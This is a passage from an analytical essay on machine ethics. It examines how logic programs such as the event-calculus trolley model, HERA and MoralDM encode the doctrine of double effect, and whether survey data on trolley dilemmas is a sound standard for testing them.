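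The natural remedy would be to test on new cases, especially held-out ones, which played no part in writing, tuning or training the system. But these programs can't be fully tested on held-out cases, because each new story needs a new program, and the person who writes it decides again what counts as an intended killing.

### A principle that does not mention trolleys

The best reply is to keep the ethical principle separate from the description of the case. Berreby and colleagues did this in a 2015 program written for an answer-set solver, a tool that searches for stable models. One part of the program describes what happens in the world and contains no ethics. A second part works out what causes or prevents what, and a third applies the doctrine of double effect to the result.

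The first part uses the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It represents change using properties that hold at certain times and events that start or end them. In this model, the train starts on section 0 of the main track and five workmen are on section 4. One person is on section 3 of a side track, and an onlooker is on a bridge. The agent can throw a switch or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track, and the same program includes both choices.

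Two kinds of event happen without any action by the agent. The train runs on to the next section, or it crashes into people on its section. A crash kills the people and stops the train.

The principle itself consists of several general rules. Without its time index, the one that matters most here is:

```
impermissible(A) <- consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2),
    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
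```

This rule forbids any action that leads to one bad event which prevents another. An event is bad if it violates a right, in this case the right to stay alive. Three similar rules cover the other combinations of causing and preventing good and bad events, and none of the rules refers to a trolley, a track or a heavy man.

If the agent pushes the onlooker, he lands on section 2. The train reaches section 1, then section 2, and crashes into him. The crash ends the train's presence on section 2, so it cannot continue to sections 3 and 4 and never reaches the five workmen, who are still on section 4. By the program's definition, the crash with the onlooker has prevented the crash with the workmen. Both crashes are bad events and the first is a consequence of the push, so the rule makes the push impermissible.

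If the agent throws the switch, the train runs along the side track and kills the person on section 3. This crash is also a bad event, but it prevents nothing, because the side track doesn't lead to the workmen and throwing the switch has already saved them. The rule therefore doesn't apply, and the program permits the act because one death weighs less than five, although nobody labelled either killing as intended or unintended.

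The same rules extend to the loop case, in which the side track leads back to the main track ahead of the workmen. The crash on the side track now stops a train that would otherwise have reached them, so it counts as preventing their deaths, and throwing the switch becomes impermissible. Double effect is usually thought to give this verdict, and here it follows from changing only the tracks.

The published test is small, though. Berreby and colleagues report the switch and push cases and add that flipping the switch becomes impermissible if the numbers of people on the two tracks are reversed. Pereira and Saptawijaya covered more cases with a less general program.

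The published output also puts the train in two places at time 1. When the agent throws the switch at time 0, the train moves onto the side track but also runs on to section 1 of the main track. The model allows only one automatic event at a time, so the train on the main track doesn't get to move, and it disappears. The printed rules do not explain why it is that train rather than the other. If both had kept moving, they would have killed the person on the side track and the five workmen at the same moment.

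### One event or two

The verdict on pushing depends on how the programmer models the crash. Berreby and colleagues made it a single event that kills the onlooker and stops the train. A programmer could reasonably split it into two events, a collision that stops the train and a death that results from the collision.

With that change, the collision prevents the workmen's deaths without violating a right by itself. The death does violate a right, but it doesn't prevent anything. Since no bad event prevents another, the rules now permit the push, even though neither the principle nor anything an observer on the bridge would see has changed.

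Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Ian needs the man's body to stop the trolley, but he could say he doesn't need the man to die. Most defenders of double effect want to reject this excuse on the grounds that the death is too closely tied to his plan. The program has no rule about closeness, so the programmer settles the question by choosing how many events to represent.

Man-in-front raises a related difficulty. In the 2015 model, a crash with any person stops the train, whatever their weight. Suppose we add a rock to the looped side track and put Jack in front of it. The crash with Jack stops the train before it reaches the rock, so the program counts his death as a means and forbids throwing the switch. Most people in Mikhail's studies permitted it. To reproduce their verdict, a programmer would have to specify which people can stop a train, and the verdict would again depend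 on weight.

### HERA and the but-for test

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that applies several moral principles to the same description of a case. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe each case with a few true-or-false variables and an equation for each consequence. With words in place of their symbols, the bystander case is:

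```
one_dies := throw
five_die := not throw
```

The programmer also enters a number for each consequence and lists what the agent intends. One death scores −1 and five deaths score −5, while avoiding them scores +1 and +5. The agent who throws the switch intends that the five do not die.

HERA's version of double effect has five conditions because it splits Mangan's condition about intention in two. The fourth forbids any bad consequence from causing a good one, and the fifth requires the direct consequences to have a positive total. HERA counts one thing as the cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first (a but-for test).

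In the bystander case, the test checks whether the five would have died if the one had survived. HERA sets `one_dies` to false and leaves everything else unchanged. The agent still throws the switch, so `five_die` stays false. Because the death did not cause the rescue and the total is −1 + 5 = 4, the act is permissible.

Lindner and colleagues do not include the footbridge case, but it takes only a small change:

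```
one_dies := push
five_die := not one_dies
```

If HERA now sets `one_dies` to false, `five_die` becomes true. The death was necessary for the rescue, so the push fails the fourth condition. Another programmer might write the same case like this:

```
body_on_track := push
one_dies := body_on_track
five_die := not body_on_track
```

Setting `one_dies` to false now changes nothing for the five, because the body is still on the track, so HERA would permit the push. The second version arguably describes more accurately how a trolley stops, but most people reject its verdict. HERA and the event calculus program are built quite differently, but in both, whoever writes the encoding has to deal with the problem of closeness.

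The two programs also treat intention differently. Berreby and colleagues equate intending a harm with using it as a means, so their program can infer intention. But it would permit a bystander to throw the switch even if he did so because he hates the man on the side track. HERA could forbid his act, but only if the programmer lists the man's death among his intentions, because the program cannot infer this itself.

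### Different causes, different means

A programmer who wants to derive "means" from causes also has to decide what a cause is. Berreby and colleagues reject a simple but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the event would not have happened without it. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own, she caused it to break, even though Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. The program therefore traces what actually brought an event about.

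In Lindner and colleagues' boat dilemma, an overloaded boat carrying four people will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. Their system, HERA, does not count the throw as a cause of his death, since he would have drowned anyway, so it permits the act under the doctrine of double effect. Lindner and colleagues accept this consequence, which Berreby and colleagues wanted to avoid.

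The two approaches can also disagree about a trolley case, even though both apply what their designers call double effect. In this version of Man-in-front, Jack is heavy enough to stop the trolley, and the rock is behind him. In the 2015 program, the crash with Jack stops the trolley, so his death is a means and the program forbids throwing the switch. Under HERA's but-for test, the rock would have saved the five without him, so his death is a side effect and HERA permits throwing the switch.

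A later paper by the same group, *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), makes the choice explicit. It distinguishes several questions about an outcome, including whether it would still have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and whether anything else could have led to it. For heavy Jack, the answer to the second question is yes, because of the rock, but somebody still has to decide how much that matters morally.

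### What counts as good

The programmer also assigns values to outcomes, and these can change the verdict. In HERA's lying dilemma, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes this, exercises and becomes healthy. Lindner and colleagues give the false belief a score of −1 and his health a score of +5. The false belief is a bad means to his health, so double effect forbids the lie. If the programmer had scored the false belief at 0, it would not have counted as a bad means, and the same principle would have permitted the lie.

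*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) puts such choices into a separate module, which anyone can inspect and replace. The paper demonstrates this with a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, treatment Alpha cures 15, kills 20 and leaves 65 unchanged.

The two versions use identical rules for double effect but define the good differently. In the first, the good consists in being helpful, so cures count as good, deaths count as bad, and unchanged patients count as neither. Alpha scores 15 − 20 = −5, and double effect forbids it. In the second, the good consists in respecting the right to life, so any outcome that doesn't kill the patient counts as good. That adds the 65 unchanged patients to the 15 cured ones, so Alpha scores 80 − 20 = 60, and double effect permits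 it.

The listing has a naming error like the one in the trolley code. The double-effect rules refer to the cost-benefit test as `benefitsCosts`, but the program defines it as `benCosts`. As printed, the double-effect rules would never reject Alpha for its poor balance of benefits and costs, so the reported verdict presumably comes from a corrected version.

The verdict can depend on a single line, as the third treatment, Gamma, shows. Gamma cures 50 patients and kills 30, but 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from those who died. The programmers entered this by listing a benefit to patients as an effect of killing. Because a bad event then leads to a good one, double effect forbids Gamma in both versions. A programmer who had seen only the totals would have entered all 50 cures as effects of the treatment. With a positive balance and no death leading to a cure in the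 model, the program would have permitted Gamma.

Berreby and colleagues say that their translation of the philosophical principles into logic is only one of many possible. Their design makes it easier to see which part of a translation produced a verdict, because a critic can replace the account of the good, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. With the trolley programs of 2009, a critic has to compare separate program listings to find where the treatment of intention changes.

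### Who writes the encoding

Lindner and colleagues say that HERA is limited because its causal models must be built by hand. As a first step away from this, they let a robot learn what people value. In their example, it starts with four equally likely hypotheses about whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. After it sees somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a death, the probability it assigns to cakes being good and deaths being bad rises from 0.25 to 0.64. The programmers chose the figures used in this calculation, including a 0.8 likelihood of seeing praise for something good. The robot also doesn't learn which events cause which, so it doesn't learn what is a means.

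A fixed principle makes a fairer test possible. One group could freeze the ethical rules, and a second group, without knowing the expected verdicts, could encode stories that the first had never seen. If several people encoded each story independently, their disagreements would show how much of the verdict depends on the encoder. Some of the tools already exist. The *Software* page of EthicAA, a French project on ethics and autonomous agents, offers a downloadable trolley program with a separate input file that users can configure. But the 2015 and 2017 papers by Berreby and colleagues and the HERA paper report no test of this kind. In all three, the researchers who wrote the principle also encoded the cases.

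## Are human moral judgements a sound standard to test against?

Even with a neutral encoding, a test needs an expected verdict. Pereira and Saptawijaya took theirs from surveys and recorded each as either "permissible" or "impermissible", although respondents to such surveys were divided, in one case almost evenly.

### The surveys behind the expected verdicts

For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to the Moral Sense Test website between September 2003 and January 2004. The visitors came from 120 countries, mostly English-speaking ones. Each read three dilemmas and a control story in random order and said whether the act described was morally permissible.

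In the control story, the agent could avoid a death at no cost. The researchers dropped the 2.7 per cent of people who accepted the death anyway, along with six who had answered a dilemma in under four seconds. To keep one story from influencing the answer to the next, their main comparisons use only the first story each person saw. These are the results for the four trolley cases they analysed:

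| Agent | Act | Role of the man's death | Called it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns a runaway train onto a side track | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Pushes a heavy man off a footbridge | Means | 11% |
| Ned | Diverts the train onto a loop, where a heavy man slows it | Means | 56% |
| Oscar | Diverts the train onto a loop, where a heavy object behind a man slows it | Side effect | 72% |

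The last three are the Footbridge, Loop Track and Man-in-front cases from the trolley programs. Denise's case is close to Bystander, except that she is a passenger on the train. Mikhail reports similarly lopsided answers in *Universal moral grammar*. Ninety per cent of his subjects would allow someone to divert the trolley, and 92 per cent said it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one person and use the organs to save five.

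Frank differs from Denise in several ways. He uses the man's body, touches him, and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Any of these differences could explain the 78-point gap between them. Hauser and colleagues therefore worded Ned's and Oscar's stories identically except for whether the man or the object slows the train. The gap between these two cases is only 16 points, but it is much better evidence that people are sensitive to the distinction between means and side effects.

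### What a one-word verdict leaves out

Pereira and Saptawijaya, following Mikhail, list the loop case as "impermissible". Yet 56 per cent of Hauser's respondents called it permissible (95 per cent confidence interval 53 to 59). According to Otsuka, most moral philosophers would agree with that majority.

A program that followed the majority in Hauser's survey would judge both Ned's and Oscar's acts permissible, even though they are the one pair of cases that isolates double effect. The influence of double effect shows up only in the percentage of people who judged each act permissible, 56% for Ned and 72% for Oscar, and is lost when both results are reduced to "permissible".

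A program that forbids pushing people to their deaths, and otherwise permits any act that saves more lives than it takes, matches the majority in all four cases. Double effect matches the majority in three and differs on Ned, whose act it forbids. The pushing rule is much cruder, and its better score is a poor reason to think people follow it, because it cannot explain why they treat Ned and Oscar differently.

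The majority on the loop case also depends on who answers. Sixty-one per cent of women and 49 per cent of men called Ned's act permissible, as did 48 per cent of people in their twenties and 61 per cent of people in their sixties. The figures for men and for people in their twenties are too close to half to establish a majority either way. The difference between the two cases is more consistent, since Oscar's act got more approval than Ned's in all 16 groups large enough to test.

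Test data copied from the published tables also needs checking, because one entry must be a misprint. It puts the share of men who allowed Frank to push the man at 90 per cent, but men made up more than half of the sample and only 11 per cent of all respondents allowed it.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger sample of 70,000 people, with at least 200 in each country. Between June 2017 and March 2019, visitors to the Moral Machine website saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order, in one of ten languages. For each case, they answered "What should the man in blue do?" by choosing one of two pictures.

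Averaged across countries, 81 per cent of participants chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. Support for sacrifice followed this order in every country, but its level varied a good deal and was much higher in the United States than in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues warn against reading this as a general gap between West and East, because support in the United States is among the highest in Western countries, and support in China and Japan is among the lowest in Eastern ones.

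The footbridge figure is a problem for anyone who wants a fixed list of correct answers. A program that forbids the push agrees with nearly nine in ten of Hauser's respondents but only about half of Awad's. The difference in wording does not readily explain this, because anyone who says the man *should* push presumably thinks he may. Awad's question, which used "should", ought therefore to have drawn less support for pushing, if anything.

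Age may be part of the explanation. Awad and colleagues cite other data in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990. In their own sample, about 20,000 participants gave personal details; three quarters of these were under 32, three quarters were men, and 73 per cent had a college education. Neither survey represents the public of any country. A verdict that was safe to assume in 2007 may no longer be safe to assume for younger people.

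Awad and colleagues also found that people were more willing to sacrifice in societies with high relational mobility, where it is easy to form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. The pressure to seem trustworthy could affect what people are willing to say or what they come to believe. If this explanation is right, a program fitted to these answers partly reflects people's caution about their reputations.

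The website's main experiment, reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), drew on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants widely favoured sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

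In other cases even the majority verdict differs between places. Rebecca Saxe describes one in Boston Review. Mike can reach a wedding on time only if he takes a bus ticket from the jacket of a well-off stranger, who could easily buy another. Most Americans say he should not take it. In Mysore, in southern India, 85 per cent of adults and 98 per cent of children say he should. A program that gives one verdict on this case will contradict the majority in one of the two places.

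### Order effects and real choices

People's answers also depend on which case they see first. The percentages for Ned and Oscar differ by 16 points, so if everyone judged both cases as they would on a first reading, at least 16 per cent would judge them differently. Only 5.8 per cent did so when they read both stories in one session. Hauser and colleagues suggest that reading two such similar stories in succession led people to answer both in the same way.

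They then contacted people who had seen only one of the two stories and had either rejected Ned's act or accepted Oscar's. After an average of 20 weeks, 207 of them judged the other story, and across both judgements 33 per cent permitted Oscar's act but not Ned's. This overstates the figure for people in general, because everyone in the group had already given one answer consistent with double effect.

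It is unclear which answers a model ought to reproduce. First answers are not influenced by an earlier story, but someone who sees both stories together may notice the difference, decide that it doesn't matter, and deliberately answer both alike. That would be reflection rather than bias, and the survey results don't show which occurred.

Professional training does not seem to remove the problem either. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios, some involving double effect, in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all the groups to a similar degree and influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Using ethicists instead of the public to judge a program would therefore not remove this source of instability.

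All these studies asked about imaginary events. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared imaginary choices with one that people believed was real. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or direct the shock to a single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did in the real one.

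Shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person, so the result is no basis for estimating how many people would really throw a switch. A small demonstration with apparent human victims had the opposite result. In 2017 a group led by the YouTuber Michael Stevens put seven people, one at a time, in what they took to be a real switching station, with five workers on one track and one on the other. Five of the seven did nothing, although large majorities in surveys approve of diverting the trolley. Seven people are too few to establish how often people would act, but neither study supports treating survey answers as a record of behaviour.

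Hauser and colleagues say that they studied judgement, not conduct. A program that reproduces their percentages has matched what people say about Denise and Frank. Designers who want a robot to act as people do would need different data. It is not obvious that they should want this, since a person who freezes beside the switch may believe, both then and afterwards, that throwing it was the right thing to do.

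### From "most people judge so" to "it is right"

Suppose that the surveys were perfect and everybody had answered after long thought. Somebody who used them to support the normative claim would still need an argument like this:

1. Most people judge that Hank may throw the switch.
2. What most people judge about such a case is right.
3. So Hank may throw the switch.

A survey supports only the first step. The second step can mean either that agreement makes an act right or that it is evidence that the act is right.

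If agreement makes an act right, then pushing the man off the bridge was wrong for Hauser's respondents and right by a narrow majority for Awad's, though the case was the same. Past errors are a more serious problem. Where most people accepted slavery, the first person to condemn it would have been mistaken by definition until enough others agreed. Limiting the claim to each society, so that taking the ticket is right in Mysore and wrong in Boston, would require a program to know where it was, and a dissenter in Mysore would still be wrong simply for being outnumbered.

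The second reading is more plausible and has some mathematical support. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, assumes that each member of a group independently has the same chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If that chance is 55 per cent, the majority in a group of 1,001 people will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but if it is 45 per cent, the majority will be wrong equally often. A survey measures how far people agree, and a large majority is compatible with either figure.

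The theorem also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If a feature of human psychology pushes everyone towards the same answer, a thousand respondents provide very little more evidence than one. The consistency that Hauser and colleagues found across ages, religions and levels of education is good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be moral insight or a shared bias.

Cushman (2014) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. He accepts that double effect accurately describes a feature of human moral judgement. But most psychological theories treat that feature as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, and he thinks this may give philosophers some reason to question its moral significance. If people would distinguish means from side effects whether or not the distinction mattered morally, their doing so is weak evidence that it matters.

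A defender of double effect can reply that an accidental origin does not make a belief false. Humans presumably did not evolve to do number theory, yet they prove theorems. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and it is much less clear what would count as checking a moral intuition. The defender can also object that the same suspicion applies to the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which has a psychological explanation too. A critic who keeps that judgement and discards double effect needs a reason for treating them differently, and that reason will rest on some moral judgement.

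### Why people's judgements still count

It is hard to do without human judgement altogether. The main evidence against a moral theory that permitted torture for fun would be that this verdict is plainly wrong. The argument that human judgement is unreliable because past majorities made moral mistakes also depends on moral judgement. People came to see that earlier majorities were wrong about slavery by thinking harder about it and listening to those it harmed.

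The philosopher John Rawls gave an influential account of how such correction works in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from their considered judgements, which exclude those they make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either one, and continue until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Thomson's change of mind about the bystander case is an example of such a revision.

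Survey answers are at best the raw material for reflective equilibrium. Hauser's respondents read each story once, and an answer given after four seconds could pass the time check. If a program applies double effect and forbids Ned's act, which 56 per cent of respondents judged permissible, an engineer will probably look for a fault in the program. A philosopher following Rawls would consider whether those respondents should reconsider, and so could not treat the survey as a settled list of correct answers.

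There is also a political argument for consulting the public. People who have to live with a machine's decisions have a claim to some say in its rules, even if they are no better than anyone else at moral philosophy. That is a reason to ask them, but it doesn't make their answers correct. It also means asking them what machines should be allowed to do. Hauser and colleagues asked whether Ned may throw a switch, and someone who says yes may still not want a machine to have the same permission. Public bodies can also have good reasons to depart from popular preferences. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving prohibited choosing between potential victims by age, while the Moral Machine's visitors widely favoured sparing the young.

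Some human judgements are still strong enough to test against. The 2.7 per cent who failed Hauser's control story accepted a death that the agent could have avoided without sacrificing anything. The other 97.3 per cent rejected it, and it is hard to think of a serious moral theory on which they were wrong. A program that got this story wrong would have a definite fault. Researchers test on trolley cases because they are hard, but their difficulty also makes them a poor source of correct answers.

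### What a model should be asked to match

The majority verdict is the easiest target to match and the least informative. The rule against pushing matches it on all four of Hauser's cases. Errors also count equally whether a program contradicts 89 per cent of people or 56 per cent. Researchers who use this target could at least leave out cases where the public is nearly evenly divided, or report them separately.

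Matching the whole distribution is more demanding, and it can expose gaps that majority verdicts don't show. Suppose everybody belongs to one of four types: those who permit all four acts, those who forbid all four, those who follow double effect, and those who forbid only the push. All four types judge Denise and Oscar alike, so the two should get equal approval, but Denise gets 89 per cent and Oscar 72. No mixture of these types fits the data, so something else must be affecting the answers. It may be a further moral consideration, or Oscar's story may be harder to follow.

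But a program could also match the distribution by permitting Ned's act at random in 56 per cent of runs, even though nobody in the population reasons that way. To find out whether a model resembles individual people, researchers would have to compare its answers with the combination of answers each person gives.

The pattern across paired cases is the best target in these studies for testing the descriptive claim. More people approved of Oscar's action than Ned's in every group that Hauser and colleagues could test. In all 42 countries, approval was highest for the switch case, lower for the loop and lowest for the footbridge, even though approval rates varied widely. A researcher could freeze a model and give it new pairs of stories that differ in one respect, such as whether the man on the side track is heavy. If people's answers change and the model's do not, or the reverse, the result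 points to a feature that the model handles differently from people.

This kind of test needs large samples and a model that can give degrees of approval. Many Labs 2, an earlier project with far fewer participants per country, found significantly more support for the switch than for the loop in only 11 of 19 countries. A program limited to "permissible" and "impermissible" cannot represent a drop from 72 to 56 per cent.

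A model could also be compared with the reasons people give, but those reasons are a weak guide to what drives their verdicts. Hauser and colleagues examined the explanations of 597 people who had judged Denise's act permissible and Frank's impermissible. They set aside 267 that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Of the other 330, only 30 per cent cited any factual difference between the cases as the basis for the judgement, though even the agent's sex would have counted. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, the figure was 41 per cent. For Ned and Oscar, only three of 23 usable explanations cited one.

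Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, found that people generally explained their judgements by saying that acting is worse than failing to act, or that physical contact makes harm worse. Their explanations generally did not mention the difference between using a harm as a means and foreseeing it as a side effect. A program that explains its verdict by deriving `intentional_killing` therefore gives a reason that most people would not give, though the derivation might still describe a process they are unaware of.

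## What does a high score against psychology experiments show?

MoralDM gave the same answer as most human participants on all eight dilemmas in one test and on 11 of 12 in another. Dehghani and colleagues took the dilemmas and the majority answers from published psychology experiments, so the scores are relevant to the descriptive claim. Judging by the published descriptions of those dilemmas, however, a one-line rule would have scored about as well.

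MoralDM uses if-then rules, as the trolley programs do, but it is not a logic program in the narrow sense. It does not search for stable models, and it relies heavily on an arithmetic module and a program that compares stories.

### How MoralDM decides the convoy case

Redirecting the food convoy would save 1,000 people in the second camp, but 100 people in the first would die. Most participants left the convoy on its original route.

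MoralDM's translator offers possible readings of each ambiguous phrase in the simplified story, and the user picks one. With names shortened, the part of the output that matters is:

```
choice(order).
choice(inaction).
causes(order, saving(1000)).
causes(order, death(100)).
causes(inaction, death(1000)).
```

MoralDM then checks a stored list of sacred values, values that people refuse to trade against other goods whatever the consequences. Dehghani's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, prints the whole list. The list includes the death of a person, the extinction of fish, the clearing of forests and the laying off of factory workers, and each of the last three is at stake in one of the test dilemmas.

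The arithmetic module adds up the consequences of each choice. Ordering the convoy to the second camp scores 1,000 − 100 = 900. Inaction scores −900, because the module counts the 1,000 deaths against it and the 100 survivors in its favour. The module then classes the two totals as close or distant:

```
close:    |A - B| <= k * max(|A|, |B|)
distant:  |A - B| >  k * max(|A|, |B|)
```

The number *k* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher *k* makes the program less sensitive to quantities. If a sacred value is involved, the module raises *k*, so that two very different numbers of lives can still count as close. Dehghani and colleagues report that the convoy totals count as close.

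The rule module handles the rest. In the notation of the trolley programs, the rule that decides this case is roughly:

```
choose(X) <- involves_sacred_value(X),
    totals_close, inaction(X).
```

Here the totals are close and a sacred value is involved, so the verdict is to leave the convoy alone. If the totals were far apart, or if no sacred value were involved, other rules would choose the option with the higher total.

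A separate module searches for a solved case with a similar structure and finds one about a road-safety programme. The programme saves 50 lives a year in one area, but the same money could save 200 in another. MoralDM had decided not to move the money. The module matches inaction in that case with inaction in the new one, and recommends leaving the convoy alone. If the two modules disagree, the 2008 version of MoralDM uses the answer from the rules.

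### The printed formulas give a different answer

The published formulas do not produce the reported result. The module first sets *k* to 1 − |*a*|/|*b*|, where *a* and *b* are the two totals, so *k* is 0 for totals of 900 and −900. It then adds ε, which equals *k*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below one half and (1 − *k*)/*k* otherwise. With *k* at 0, ε should also be 0, but Dehghani and colleagues give it as 1.

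Even with their value of *k*, the totals are not close. Raising *k* to 1 allows a difference of at most 900, but 900 and −900 differ by 1,800. The totals therefore count as distant, and the program should choose the higher one and redirect the convoy. No permitted value of *k* would make the totals close, because a positive and a negative number always differ by more than the size of either.

The same formulas and figures appear in the dissertation and in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, which gives the fullest account of the arithmetic. The dissertation's appendix prints many of the rules but not the code that computes *k*, ε and the final comparison, so the program may have computed something else. The printed rules pass the two consequences of a single choice, −100 and 1,000, to that code instead of the totals for the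 two choices, though these values also come out as distant.

The formulas do give the reported answer if the module ignores the minus sign and compares 100 with 1,000. Then *k* starts at 0.9 and ε is about 0.11. The sacred value raises *k* to about 1.01. The difference of 900 is below 1.01 × 1,000, so the two numbers count as close. Without a sacred value, *k* would fall to about 0.79, and the numbers would count as distant.

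But if the program did this, the quantities no longer affect the verdict. The starting value of *k* comes from the same two numbers the module then compares, so their difference always falls exactly on the boundary between close and distant. Any increase in *k* makes the numbers close, and any decrease makes them distant. The printed rules also adjust *k* for the causal structure of the story, but never by enough to cancel the effect of a sacred value. The rule module would therefore recommend inaction whenever a sacred value was involved, even if redirecting the convoy would kill one person and save a million.

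The main 2008 paper and the dissertation also describe the causal adjustment differently. In a 2007 study by Waldmann and Dieterich, people were more willing to throw a bomb onto a person than to throw a person onto a bomb. When someone acts on the source of the harm, such as the bomb, MoralDM becomes less sensitive to numbers in the paper but more sensitive in the dissertation, which fits the finding better. Both publications report the same perfect score on the first test, so either one description is wrong or the score did not depend on this part of the model.

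### The three experiments

The first experiment used four dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich and four, including the convoy, from Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* (1999). The translator handled all eight. The second experiment used all 12 dilemmas from Ritov and Baron's first experiment, on subjects such as traffic accidents, nature preserves and Israeli settlements.

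| Test | MoralDM | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Second experiment | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

In the first experiment, the analogy module failed on the opening dilemma because its memory was empty, and on two others because no stored case had a similar causal structure. In one dilemma with an unusual structure, a torpedo is about to kill six soldiers, and destroying the torpedo would kill three others elsewhere. After each dilemma, the researchers stored the decision only if it was correct, so the module drew only on answers that agreed with people's.

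In the second experiment, the translator could not handle eight of the 12 dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand. This brought back much of the risk of tailorability that the translator was meant to reduce. The rules failed on four dilemmas, in one case because nothing in the program indicated that Israelis might treat Israeli land as sacred. The analogy module gave the majority answer in three of those four, partly by comparison with a dilemma about a nature preserve.

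Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues report in *MoralDM*, a shorter paper on the same system, that the analogy module had access to the other 11 dilemmas and their solutions each time. The two experiments share four dilemmas, so MoralDM matched the majority on 15 of 16 different cases.

Some of these cases had also helped to tune the program. The analogy module accepts a stored case only if its similarity score is above a threshold. Dehghani chose the threshold by trying values between 0.35 and 0.6 on four dilemmas picked at random from the test set and keeping the one that worked best, 0.45. In his worked example, the convoy matches a dilemma about factory jobs with a score of 0.474, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the match.

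The third experiment tested whether the analogy module improves with experience. Dehghani and colleagues took the eight solved dilemmas from the first experiment and formed all 254 possible libraries containing one to seven of them. They then tested the module with each library on the dilemmas that library left out. As the libraries grew, the module gave more correct answers (r = 0.97) and less often gave no answer (r = −0.95). Its share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant.

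The 254 libraries make the experiment look larger than it is. They yield 1,016 test decisions, but these come from only eight dilemmas, each tested 127 times. The correlations are calculated from only seven averages, one for each library size. With seven cases in memory, only eight tests are possible, so the 25 per cent error rate means two wrong answers. Extra cases helped the module answer more often, but there is no sign that they made it less likely to be wrong.

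Dehghani also takes the result as evidence that, as people gain experience, they rely less on calculation and more on recognising familiar cases. But he ran the analogy module by itself, so the experiment could not show a shift away from calculation.

### A one-line rival

Dehghani and colleagues write that participants chose the option with the lower total utility in all eight dilemmas of the first experiment. A program with the single rule "choose the option with the lower total" would therefore also score eight out of eight. The rule is absurd as a moral principle, since following it would mean leaving a child to drown when you could throw her a rope.

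"Do nothing" is a more sensible rival, and researchers already had evidence for it. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, found that people preferred inaction to action even when inaction would lead to change. *The omission strategy* (2011) describes the same tendency in dilemmas like the food convoy, where inaction leads to a worse outcome. The MoralDM rule that decides the convoy case also recommends inaction.

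The first result is less clear for the four dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani and colleagues present these as choices between two acts with equal outcomes. For example, you can either throw a bomb onto a patio, where it will kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. Neither act has a lower total and neither is inaction, so if the program received the dilemmas in this form, the rival would need a second line, "act on the threat and not on a person". It would then match all eight majority answers with two lines.

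The same problem affects the 12 dilemmas in the second experiment. Dehghani writes that in every dilemma he used, cost-benefit analysis failed to predict people's answers. With only two options, a rule that always contradicts cost-benefit analysis would then be right every time and score 12, while MoralDM scored 11. However, the shorter paper describes the two options in these dilemmas as having equal utilities. That is plainly wrong for the convoy and the road-safety programme, but if it is true of any of the other dilemmas, the contrary rule would give no answer for those.

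The choice of dilemmas also left most of the rule module untested. Dehghani and colleagues point out that only one of its three methods can go against the higher total. If people went against the higher total in all eight dilemmas, that method produced all eight of the module's correct answers. The experiment could not show whether MoralDM can predict when people choose the higher total. A fairer test would add cases such as moving a printing budget from an office of 50 people to one of 200. The one-line rule would probably get such cases wrong, while MoralDM might get them right.

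### Why a coin is the wrong comparison

The reported p-value, below 0.005, is consistent with comparing the results to a coin toss for each dilemma. The probability of guessing correctly eight times in a row is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, which is about 0.004. The probability of guessing at least 11 out of 12 correctly is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.003.

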